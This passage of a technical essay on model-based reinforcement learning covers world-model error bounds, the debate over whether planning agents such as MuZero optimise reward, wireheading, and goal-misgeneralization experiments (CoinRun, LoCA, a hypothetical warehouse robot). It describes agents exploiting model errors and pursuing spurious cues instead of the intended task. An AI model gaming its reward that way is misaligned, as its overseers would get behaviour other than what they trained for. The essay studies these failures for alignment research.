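Second, suppose that $\pi$ gets more reward than $\pi'$ in the environment but less in the model, by more than $\varepsilon$ in each case. The model's errors for the two policies must then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither error can exceed $B$, so this is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$.

With an error of 0.01, the limits are:

| Discount | Effective horizon, also the maximum return | Largest wrong ranking that the theorem doesn't exclude |
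|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 256 |

The last row uses the same discount as MuZero on Atari and Dreamer 4 in Minecraft. At that discount, the model's error would have to be about nine in a million to reduce 256 to 1.

An example shows that the worst case can occur. The robot earns 1 for every step it keeps working and can use either of two aisles. One is safe, and the other has a 1% chance at every step of a jam that permanently stops the robot. The model swaps the two aisles, so none of its probabilities is wrong by more than 0.01. Always using the safe aisle is worth 333 and always using the other is worth 77, but the model reverses these values and prefers the worse aisle by 256.

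These numbers don't describe MuZero or Dreamer directly. The theorem assumes finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and a reward function that the environment and the model share, so the safe horizon leaves out errors in a learned reward predictor. The theorem also covers the worst case, in which, at every step, the model is wrong at the one place that matters. A model can have the largest possible error, 1, and still do no harm. In the first version of the lift, where the robot's choices didn't affect its reward, the model that always predicted floor 2 had this error but gave every policy its correct value. The formula would still allow it a horizon of only 2 at a tolerance of 1. The theorem also evaluates policies by running the model over the full horizon, whereas MuZero and DreamerV3 look ahead for a limited number of steps and use a value network for the rest.

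### Short rollouts, ensembles and pessimism

Stopping early does help, and the argument for the safe horizon extends to this case. Suppose the model runs for $k$ steps and a value network then gives the policy's exact value for the state it has reached. In the worst case, the model's state first departs from the real one at step $j$ with probability $\delta(1-\delta)^{j-1}$, and from then on the predicted return can be wrong by at most $\gamma^j/(1-\gamma)$. The error in value is therefore at most

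$$B_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta(1-\delta)^{j-1}\,\frac{\gamma^j}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.997$, this gives 16 for 5 steps and 48 for 16 steps, the length of DreamerV3's imagined trajectories. If the model runs indefinitely, the sum rises to 256 again. But no real value network is exact. DreamerV3's critic learns mostly from imagined returns, and MuZero's value network learns mostly from earlier searches where reward is rare, so model errors can also affect either network's value estimates.

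Lowering the discount also shortens the horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a 2015 result that a planner with little data should use a shorter horizon than the task calls for. But with a low discount, the reward for delivering a crate that takes a minute to fetch counts for almost nothing when the agent chooses its actions.

Another remedy is to estimate where the model is unreliable by training an ensemble, a group of models that learn separately from the same data, usually from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. Suppose five models predict returns of 120, 40, 60, 95 and 35 for parking beside the glare, and 59, 61, 60, 58 and 62 for delivering crates. The averages are 70 and 60, so a robot that compares averages still parks. A pessimistic robot subtracts a measure of the spread,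 here the standard deviation, from each average. Parking then scores about 37 and delivering about 59, so it delivers.

Model-based policy optimization (Janner et al., 2019) combines an ensemble with short rollouts. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020), a method for learning from fixed recordings, is more pessimistic and treats any step into uncertain territory as a step into a state the agent can never leave. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits MOReL with strong guarantees on how far its policy can fall short of the best one. Ha and Schmidhuber were more cautious about uncertainty estimates in general. They thought PILCO, an earlier system that used a Bayesian model to track its uncertainty, reduced exploitation without fully solving it.

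Disagreement among models can't reveal an error they all share. If the encoder maps glare to nearly the same latent state as a lit pad, five reward predictors trained on the same recordings may all predict about 90 for glare, and subtracting their tiny spread barely changes the estimate.

New experience also corrects shared errors, as long as training continues. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between acting in the environment and retraining the model, and suggested rewarding the agent for reaching places where the model predicts badly. MuZero and DreamerV3 alternate in this way, but without the extra reward. The robot still has to drive to the glare before training can lower the predicted reward, and such a mistake does little harm in a video game but may do more in a warehouse. Dreamer 4 never acts in the environment while it learns, so it relies instead on a penalty for departing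 from the players' behaviour, which serves the same purpose as pessimism.

Pessimism also changes the agent's objective to predicted reward minus a penalty for unfamiliarity. If a robot doesn't collect a crate from an aisle it has never visited, it may be avoiding the aisle even though its reward predictor gives a high value for delivering the crate.

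## Judge whether search or the trained networks set the aim

Before each move, a MuZero agent's search combines the outputs of a policy network, a value network and, in Atari, a reward predictor. The policy network may favour an action that paid off in training while the search predicts a higher return from another. What the agent pursues then depends on which one determines its move. Alex Turner, Gwern Branwen and Steven Byrnes, who write about AI alignment, have argued over what planning agents of this kind optimise.

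### The dispute

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. For example, a reward optimizer trained with reward for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward only updates the network, strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing images of trash and cans then, so the update strengthens its responses to them. If the robot later learns how the button works, nothing in its training so far favours pressing it.

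Contrary to a common objection, Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as seeking reward. He also rejects arguments based on theorems that guarantee convergence on the policy with the highest return, because they assume thorough exploration, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

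In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, although he had written that he expected its main lessons to hold more widely. In a later exchange he said that an agent that plans optimises reward if most of its optimisation comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would meet this criterion, but Turner denies that AlphaZero does. DeepMind gave AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, the rules of its games. AlphaZero's search follows those rules, but it judges most positions with a network that learned from past results. Turner thinks this network may have learned to favour anything that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger.

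Gwern replied that tree search removes such errors. With enough simulations, the tree covers the whole game, every line ends in an actual win or loss, and the network's estimates stop mattering. He describes the network as a cache of approximate answers that a longer search would compute exactly, and argues that adding a cache to a function doesn't change what it computes. As evidence, he points to Go and chess programs that give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take large risks when they are behind. Their search passes wins and losses up the tree but not the margin of victory.

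The sacrifices are good evidence that these programs don't pursue captures for their own sake. But they don't show whether the programs pursue winning or reward, because in Go the reward is 1 exactly when the program wins. Turner lists winning among the correlates of reward that AlphaZero might have learned. His reward optimizer would behave differently from a program that pursues winning only if it could get reward without winning or win without reward, which no legal move in Go allows.

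In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that a planning agent's aim comes from what it has learned about reward. The agent can't use the real reward function to score an imagined future, so it uses its own reward predictor and value function, which both take variables of its world model as input. Byrnes pictures the agent as a planner with desires, together with a simple process that edits those desires whenever the reward received differs from the reward predicted. Together they form a reward-maximising system, but the planner alone pursues whatever its learned functions currently rate highly. He cites MuZero as an example of work on such agents.

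A planner like this could come to want the reward signal itself if its world model included a concept of that signal. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent wants a higher reward signal other things being equal, from a strong drive, in which it wants nothing else. He expects a weak drive at most. Credit for an unexpected reward may go partly to the signal, but it also goes to food, friendship and whatever else the agent was thinking about. Once a concept predicts the reward correctly, there is no error left to shift the desire to something else. Someone who learned as a child that candy is good doesn't start craving certain neural signals after learning that they predict the same reward. Similarly, when MuZero's reward predictor is always right, there is no reward loss to make it switch from the lamp to the crate.

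### What a correct value function would be

In a related post, Byrnes wrote that the value function is bound to differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. The reward function may depend on a button or a camera, whereas the value function depends on the variables of the world model. Demski objected that nobody should want the two to be equal, since reward scores the present moment and value scores everything that follows. If an agent gets reward for being high up, a place near the top of a slide has high reward but low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. A value function is correct if it solves Bellman's equation for the given reward function and world model. Byrnes accepted this and revised his claim to say that the value function may differ from the expected *sum* of rewards.

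This makes part of the dispute measurable. Comparing the value network's output with the return the agent goes on to earn, across many situations, would test whether MuZero's value network has learned the designers' reward. Demski also suggested that good predictions on average are not enough and that the value function should never be catastrophically wrong. The second condition is important because search looks for the highest estimate, so one large overestimate can outweigh many accurate ones.

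### What unlimited search would converge on

Gwern's convergence argument depends on a correct model, true rewards at the end of each line of play, and enough simulations. AlphaZero has the first two, since the rules give it every next position and the result of every finished game. MuZero has only learned estimates of both, so unlimited search would converge on the plan with the highest *predicted* return, which counts any rewards the model predicts wrongly.

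In board games, the result of unlimited search is further from the true game tree. MuZero predicts no rewards there, and its search doesn't detect when a game has ended, so every value in even an infinite search tree would come from the value network. Those values might be accurate, but search alone couldn't make them accurate.

Real searches are also too short to make the value network's influence negligible. With 50 simulations, a path can be at most 50 steps deep. At a discount of 0.997, the value estimate at the end of a 50-step path still has a weight of $0.997^{50} = 0.86$, and the weight falls below 1% only after more than 1,500 steps. Searching every path to that depth is infeasible, since a full tree for a game with 18 actions would already have about 1.9 million branches at its fifth level.

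Gwern also claims that the value estimates come from the reward signal, so they improve with training. This is reasonable for Go, where an agent can play millions of games and every loss is harmless. Byrnes doubts that it extends to an advanced agent in the real world, where the environment changes, there are too many possible actions to explore, and some mistakes are irreversible.

What survives is a weaker claim: search pushes the agent's choices towards higher predicted return, and training passes the push on to the policy network. A formula that DeepMind researchers used in some experiments with MuZero shows how this happens. Instead of copying visit counts, the policy network there learns to match

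$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

where $\pi(a)$ is its current probability for an action and $Q(a)$ is the search's estimate of the return. Suppose the policy network gives action A a probability of 0.95 and action B 0.05, and the search rates B higher by 0.1. Each round of training then multiplies the odds in favour of B by $e$, about 2.7. After three rounds, B is slightly ahead, provided that the network matches its target exactly and the search's estimates don't change. In this sense the policy network is a cache, as Gwern says, but it caches the estimates of a search that relies on other trained networks.

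### What fifty simulations can overrule

Search can correct the policy network only on actions that the search tries. In the earlier example, 42 of 50 visits went to an action to which the policy network assigned a probability of 0.05, but the example assumed that the search had already tried both actions once. MuZero starts each search with no visits and a value estimate of 0 for every action.

Suppose again that the policy network gives A 0.95 and B 0.05. The search finds that A's rescaled value is 0.9, and B's would turn out to be 1.0. Until the search tries B, the selection rule compares

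$$A:\; 0.9 + 0.95 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n} \cdot 1.25 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0 + 0.05 \cdot \sqrt{n} \cdot 1.25$$

where $n$ is the number of simulations so far. (The logarithm in the full rule adds about 0.01 to the 1.25.) B's side is the larger only from $n = 240$. With a budget of 50, the agent never tries B, and MuZero never runs its reward predictor on that action. Its output could be 1 or 1,000 and the agent would still choose A. B collects more visits than A only when the budget is a little over 500.

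During training, MuZero mixes random noise into the policy network's probabilities at the root. With a quarter of the weight on noise, B's probability averages about 0.16, and the search tries it after 29 simulations. Training can therefore uncover errors in the policy network that the frozen agent would keep making.

So a deployed MuZero agent pursues the option with the highest predicted return among those its policy network selects for the search, not necessarily the highest overall. This counts against Gwern's picture when the search budget is small. It also complicates Byrnes's, since his planner has no separate policy network that selects which plans to evaluate.

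### Taking the search away

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measures how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's scores on eight tasks. Two are the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and a third is Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. The fourth is Sokoban, where the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo some wrong pushes. The fifth is Go on a 9×9 board, against a program of strong amateur level. The other three are simulated control tasks, in which the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), make a cheetah run and make a humanoid stand up.

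MuZero uses search to compute the policy network's training targets and to choose moves, both during training and in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that kept only some of these uses. When they removed search from the training targets, they kept a one-step lookahead. In the test, all the versions in the table choose moves with the policy network alone. An untrained network scores 0, and the full MuZero, which also searches in the test, scores 100.

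| Task | Search for both training targets and training moves | Search for training moves only | Search for training targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
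| Median | 90.3 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

In all of the eight tasks except Go and Acrobot, an agent that trained with search kept at least 87% of the full score when it acted without search. In Go, removing search at test time reduced the share of games won from 72% to 40%.

These results don't settle the matter under Turner's criterion, because the answer depends on whether one counts training. Search during play adds little in most of the tasks. But a version trained with only one-step lookahead and tested without search had a median score of only 46.7, so much of the policy network's skill comes from searches during training. Those searches used predicted rewards and values, so a trained policy network may carry an aim acquired through search, even if it no longer needs search to pursue it.

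The comparison may also overstate what search adds in Acrobot, because the agent without search acted more randomly. It sampled its actions from the policy network's probabilities, while the full MuZero lowered its temperature by 5% every 5,000 training steps and was almost always taking its most-visited action by the end of Acrobot's 5 million steps. Schrittwieser and colleagues avoided this problem by having their agent without search take the policy network's most probable action. In Ms. Pacman, search still gave a visible gain throughout training, and in Go the gain from longer searches was much larger.

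Hamrick and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on five tasks with a model that also learned to predict observations, which makes it somewhat more like Dreamer's. Final scores barely changed. The agents started improving sooner on four of the five tasks, and in Acrobot the version that used search only to compute training targets now earned some reward. The role of search doesn't seem to depend much on whether the latent state has to support reconstructing observations, though none of these agents was a Dreamer agent.

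### More search, a better model and a blunter planner

If search corrected the networks' errors, more search should improve a trained agent's play. Hamrick and colleagues tested trained agents with up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, Minipacman got worse, and the others showed no overall effect. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual budget. Guei and colleagues likewise found that small search budgets generally preserved playing strength in all five of their games.

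Gwern could fairly blame the learned model for these losses, so Hamrick and colleagues also let the agents search with the real environment simulator, which is close to the condition he assumes. Scores tended to rise with the number of simulations in every task except Hero, but the median gain over the usual agent was only about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled at 625 simulations, but the simulator also gave that agent information it normally lacks, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so the gain probably overstates the benefit of a better model.

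An accurate model could not make up for networks that performed poorly in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the game's simulator helped more than search with the learned model, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new mazes. With the learned model, scores dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations. With the simulator, scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations, a decline that Hamrick and colleagues attribute to errors in the value and policy networks.

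The most informative experiment replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action before going deeper, ignores the policy network and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search, whether it used the learned model or the simulator. With the simulator, the value network was the only trained component left. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent that used five simulations to look one step ahead at every action did much worse than the policy network alone.

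Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors for actions the policy network rarely takes, because the agent has little experience of what follows them. Breadth-first search exposes these errors, while ordinary MuZero seldom reaches them. This bears on Byrnes's view. If a MuZero agent's goal were whatever its value network rates highest, the breadth-first agent would pursue that goal more faithfully than the ordinary one. Since the breadth-first agent plays terribly, either the goal is nothing like the task, or the value network's output counts as a goal only in states the policy network leads to. The second reading fits better with how well the ordinary agent plays. It also matches He and colleagues' finding that search without guidance from either network failed in two games out of three.

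### Training with very small budgets

A search can also be too small to teach the policy network anything new. With 18 actions and 5 simulations, at least 13 actions go unvisited, and the usual training target gives each of them zero probability. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), Grill and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with 5 and with 50 simulations per move, averaging 8 runs, and compared it with a variant that regularises the policy instead of relying on visit counts alone. At 50 simulations, the two did about equally well. At 5, both did worse, but the variant learned faster and ended with a much higher score. The standard version matched the variant at about 24 simulations per move.

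In experiments with the exponential target, Hamrick and colleagues found that two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well. Larger training budgets helped overall, but too many simulations did harm in many tasks. Tree depth mattered less than one might expect, since training with two-step lookahead gave reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go. A search that shallow can't extend to the end of most Go games, so the training signal must reach the policy network largely through the value network's estimates.

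### Finding the component that decides

All these experiments measure scores on the task the agent trained for, where the policy network, value network and reward predictor mostly favour the same actions. A warehouse robot whose three networks had all learned to favour lit pads could score well in all of them, because lit pads and delivered crates occurred together in training. Finding out which component sets the aim requires freezing the networks and putting the agent in a situation where the candidate aims conflict.

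Suppose a crate is waiting in an aisle and someone has switched on the lamp over the empty pad. The robot, which runs 50 simulations per move, drives to the door side and sits idle for the rest of the shift. Four changes help to show whether search or the trained networks caused this.

| Change to the frozen robot | It still drives to the lit view | It now fetches the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove search and take the policy network's most probable action | The policy network has this habit by itself | The search's estimates drew the robot to the lit view |
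| Raise the budget from 50 to 800 simulations | The estimates favour the lit view, or the search still hasn't tried the crate | The estimates favour the crate, but 50 simulations were too few to overrule the policy network |
| Replace the value network's outputs with returns earned in a simulator | The value network is not the sole cause | The value network overrated the lit view or underrated the crate |
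| Replace predicted rewards with those the simulator delivers | The reward predictor is not the sole cause | The reward predictor was the cause |

The visit counts resolve the ambiguity in the second row by showing whether the search tried the first step towards the crate. If it never did, the experimenter can give all actions equal probability at the root and keep using the policy network deeper in the tree. Removing the policy network everywhere would introduce the errors that ruined the breadth-first agent, and the robot's behaviour would then reflect those errors more than its ordinary aim.

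To replace a value, the experimenter replays the branch's actions in the simulator, lets the robot continue from there and records the discounted return. Setting the value network's output to zero is easier but misleading. If the crate is 15 steps away and the tree is 8 steps deep, the search would find no reward for fetching the crate, and the robot would seem indifferent to crates even if the search was just too shallow to reach one. The return also depends on how the robot acts after the branch ends. If it abandons crates as soon as it picks them up, even a correct value for fetching one will be low, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a competent policy in control from that point.

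Two components can share the same fault. If the value network and the reward predictor both favour the lit view, replacing only one may not change what the robot does, and it will go back to the crate only when both are replaced.

A deployed DreamerV3 agent acts without using search, its critic or its reward predictor, so the comparable experiment has to include training. The experimenter makes two copies of the agent, corrects the reward predictor in one and the critic in the other, and continues to train each copy's actor in imagination while holding the corrected network fixed. If only the copy with the corrected reward predictor goes back to fetching crates, the original predictor was maintaining the actor's habit.

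## Change the reward or the cues and see what the agent keeps pursuing

Replacing networks inside a frozen robot shows which component decides its moves, but not whether that component responds to the crate, the lit pad or whatever scores highest. To find out, an experimenter can change what earns reward, separate the crate from the cues that accompanied it in training, or give the robot a new reward predictor, and then watch what the robot keeps doing.

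Suppose the warehouse has a north pad and a south pad, and each shift ends with a delivery. In training, a delivery to the north pad earned a reward of 4 and one to the south pad earned 2. Only the north pad has a lamp, which came on whenever a crate rested there. The three candidate answers predict different behaviour.

| Change | Pursues crates on the north pad | Pursues the lit-pad pattern | Pursues predicted reward |
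|---|---|---|---|
| North deliveries now earn 1, and the robot learns this only from shifts spent beside the north pad | Goes on delivering north | Goes on driving to where the north pad looks lit | Delivers south, even from places it has not visited since the change |
| The lamp shines over the empty pad and stays dark over a loaded one | Delivers to the dark pad | Drives to the lit view without a crate | Takes whichever course its predictor rates higher |
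| A new reward predictor gives reward only for parking at the charger | Goes on delivering north | Goes on driving to the lit view | Parks at the charger, once its other networks have caught up |

The same robot can match different columns in different tests, because changing the reward or the predictor shows whether behaviour follows the predictor's output, while moving the lamp shows what that output depends on. If the robot maximises predicted reward and its predictor tracks crates, it will park at the charger when the predictor changes and deliver crates to a dark pad when the lamp moves.

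### A reward that changes in one place

Neuroscientists distinguish planning from habit in animals and people partly by how quickly new information about one place changes behaviour elsewhere. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to learning agents in a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. In task A, the reward is 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2. In task B, the reward for T1 is 1 and the reward for T2 is still 2. There are no other rewards, and an agent that starts close to T1 can't get away from it.

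The agent trains on task A until its behavior has settled. It then moves to task B but starts every episode next to T1, so it learns that T1 now gives a reward of 1 but doesn't see the rest of the environment. Finally, it trains on task B everywhere. During this last phase, the experimenters regularly freeze the agent's learning, start it about midway between the end points, and count how often it reaches T2 in time.

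The reward changes in one spot, but the best move changes almost everywhere. With a discount of 0.97, which they used in a small gridworld, 4 at T1 is worth more than 2 at T2 unless T1 is at least 23 steps farther away. After the change, T2 is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther away. The score is

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of episodes that reach T2 in the $i$-th evaluation and $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. A regret of 0 means that the agent had already redirected its behaviour everywhere after seeing only the area around T1.

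In the gridworld, an agent that learned a table of one-step transitions and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of 0, even with a learning rate ten times smaller. A model-free agent, Sarsa(λ), had a regret of about 14,900 steps. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of MountainCar with T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom. They varied the share of random noise that the search mixes into the policy network's probabilities at the root.

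| Agent on MountainCar | Regret when trained on task B from scratch (thousands of steps) | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| MuZero, noise 0.1 | 20.86 | 5.93 |
| MuZero, noise 0.2 | 15.21 | 2.24 |
| MuZero, noise 0.4 | 19.42 | 4.35 |

MuZero redirected its behaviour much faster than the model-free agent, but far from immediately. Doubling the search to 100 simulations made no substantial difference. With noise of 0.6 or more, MuZero no longer found the right policy. PlaNet could not learn the task at all, probably because the car needs 80 to 120 steps to reach an end point, far more than in the tasks PlaNet had solved before.

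MuZero does switch, so it doesn't seem to have a fixed attachment to T1, but the results also don't fit a planner that acts on the latest predicted reward everywhere. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that the cause was parts of the agent that depend on its past policy. In the gridworld, a model that predicted five steps ahead in one jump, assuming the agent's usual behaviour, had a regret of about 34,800, compared with 1,700 for a one-step model with the same limited planning.

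### Old recordings and old values

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They compared the agent's average return with the best policy's in every phase, and called an agent adaptive only if it came close to the best both before the change and while it was confined to the area around T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm, seen from above as an image, has to hold its tip on a target. There were two targets, in opposite corners.

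Neither agent adapted, because of the replay buffer, which stores the recorded experience that the world model trains on. With all the old recordings still in the buffer, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the experimenters emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with random play, the predictions for T1 became correct, but the predictor lost what it had learned about rewards everywhere else.

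In a later experiment on the same task, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 for T1, which now paid 1. That is still more than the 2 at T2. An agent that faithfully pursued predicted reward would therefore have kept going to T1, exactly like an agent attached to T1 itself. If a share $p$ of the recordings at T1 are old, a predictor that outputs the average will give

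$$4p + 1\,(1-p) = 1 + 3p,$$

which exceeds 2 whenever more than a third of them are old. An experimenter who runs the north-pad test should thus read the predictor's output for both pads before concluding anything from where the robot drives.

MuZero can fail even with a perfect reward predictor. Wan and colleagues point out that its training takes the value of a later position from an old search result stored with the recording. Suppose the robot is 30 steps from the north pad and 40 from the south pad, and the discount is 0.99. Before the change, its position was worth $4 \times 0.99^{30} = 2.96$. Now the most it can get is $2 \times 0.99^{40} = 1.34$. The training target adds ten recorded rewards of 0 to the stored value of the position ten steps on, $4 \times 0.99^{20} = 3.27$, which discounts to 2.96 again. Even if the predictor outputs exactly 1 for the north pad, a search too shallow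 to reach the pad relies on the old value, and the robot sets off north. Recomputing the stored values with the current networks should remove this fault.

Return alone can also mislead, because it can make an agent whose behaviour has not changed look more adaptable than others. In their gridworld, Wan and colleagues found that Sarsa(λ) earned more after the change than two planning agents that had failed to adapt. Sarsa(λ) still walked to T1 and collected 1, while the planners wandered back and forth and mostly collected nothing.

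An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest recording when it is full. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the buffer problem by deleting the oldest recording near the new one instead. They measured nearness with a network that had learned from random play to place states close together when a single action separates them. New experience at T1 therefore replaces old experience at T1 and leaves the recordings of T2 in place. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on whole sequences, so for them the researchers kept the old sequences but blanked out the outdated rewards. Both agents then came close to the best possible return, and DreamerV2's prediction for T1 fell to about 1. On MountainCar, a simpler agent with this buffer stored about 30,000 recordings, whereas the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed.

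This is good evidence that the earlier failures came from the data rather than from a lasting tendency to pursue T1. But the tasks were easy, since the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target and random play is enough to learn which states are neighbours.

Later work has mostly changed the environment's dynamics rather than its rewards. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 agent that monitors its error in predicting latent states and discards old recordings when it detects a change. A change in reward alone would barely affect that error, so this agent would probably miss the north pad's new rate. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the age of a recording is a poor guide to its usefulness when old conditions return. The same should hold for rewards that alternate. If the north pad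 gave a reward of 4 every winter and 1 every summer, a robot that forgot locally would have to relearn the rate twice a year. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), which adapts DreamerV3 to changes in real robots, leaves changes to the reward function for future work.

### The coin and the end of the level

LoCA changes the reward at a location. Finding out whether the agent was pursuing the location itself or something that happened to be there requires separating the two, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

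*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. Given enough training levels and time, its agents learned a near-optimal policy for all levels. The obstacles varied between levels, so agents learned to get past them, but the coin was always at the far right. Even a perfect score on new levels therefore can't show whether an agent was pursuing the coin or just moving right.

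An agent that ignores a randomly placed coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate implied, even when training had always put it at the end. The agents might have been weakly pursuing the coin, but *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, suggests a more mundane explanation for a similar edge of 3.63%. An agent that has learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends survives longer, and so runs into more coins by accident.

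The amount of training variation needed to fix the problem differs from case to case. In *Goal Misgeneralization*'s replication of CoinRun, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with cheese near the top right corner, and the agents kept heading for the corner unless the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

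Another of their mazes contained keys and chests, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth collecting. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. A MuZero agent could make this mistake even if its reward predictor were perfect. The predictor would correctly output 0 for every key, but the value network would have learned to predict more future reward when the agent holds more keys.

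Langosco and colleagues used model-free agents and did not repeat the test with MuZero or Dreamer. A world model would make the ambiguity easier to inspect but would not remove it, because its reward predictor could learn to respond to the wall instead of the coin. Before running the agent, one could show the model a coin in mid-level and then a bare wall, and read the predicted reward for each. If the predicted reward for the wall was high, the error would be in the predictor. If the predictor was right and the agent still ran past the coin, the fault would lie in the value or policy network.

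The warehouse version needs pictures of a crate on a dark pad and of a lit, empty pad, and the robot must be competent in both situations. Langosco and colleagues checked their agents' competence by separately counting how often the agents died or got stuck.

### A new reward predictor in an old world model

If a model-based agent's aim lies in its reward predictor, it should be possible to change the aim by changing only the predictor. The closest large-scale example is Plan2Explore, from *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020). It builds on the first version of Dreamer and runs in two stages.

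In the first stage the agent receives no reward for any task. Five small networks learn to predict the encoding of the next image, and the agent earns an internal reward wherever they disagree:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction and $K = 5$. Disagreement shrinks with experience, so the agent moves on to new situations. In the second stage, the researchers supply a reward function, such as one for walking or for doing a flip. They train a new reward predictor to reproduce it from the recorded latent states, then train a new actor and critic in imagination. On 20 simulated control tasks, an agent that had never practised the task came close to the performance of a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward throughout training.

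One world model thus supported a search for novelty and then standing, walking, running and flipping, which is hard to explain if the model contained the aim. But Sekar and colleagues replaced the actor and critic as well as the predictor, so their result shows that a new agent trained in an old world model pursues the new reward. It doesn't show whether an existing agent would change course.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) gave PlaNet and Dreamer several reward predictors, each responsible for a different part of the environment. In the LoCA test, when the agent detects an unexpected reward, it identifies the predictor for that part of the environment, deletes the old recordings for that part, and freezes the rest of the world model. In every run the agents settled on three predictors, one for T1,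 one for T2 and one for everything else. Both PlaNet and Dreamer adapted, and faster than with the buffer that forgets locally.

PlaNet plans anew at every step by adding up predicted rewards, and it has no value or policy network that could keep it pursuing an old goal. The rest of the model was frozen, so the new predictor at T1 must have redirected its behaviour. For PlaNet, the third column of the table is therefore correct about changes of this kind, at least on a task where the targets are close. Dreamer's actor and critic had to learn from the corrected predictions before its behaviour could change.

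That extra step can fail. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-based tasks in succession, keeping all recordings. On one of the earlier tasks, the final returns in three runs were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, all below the pass mark of 0.6. The reward predictor still distinguished successful steps from unrewarded ones. The gap between its outputs for the two was 0.99 to 1.06 times the gap measured when the agent had just learned the task, and it did not predict reward when the weakened policy failed.

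Nijjer then froze the whole world model and retrained only the actor in imagination. After 20,000 steps, the usual DreamerV3 update had not restored the skill in any of the three runs. One run's return climbed to 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, and another's collapsed to 0. In a second attempt from the same starting states, the actor imitated the best quarter of its own imagined trajectories, as scored by the frozen reward and value networks. This restored the skill in all three runs within 7,500 steps, with returns rising to between 0.85 and 0.92.

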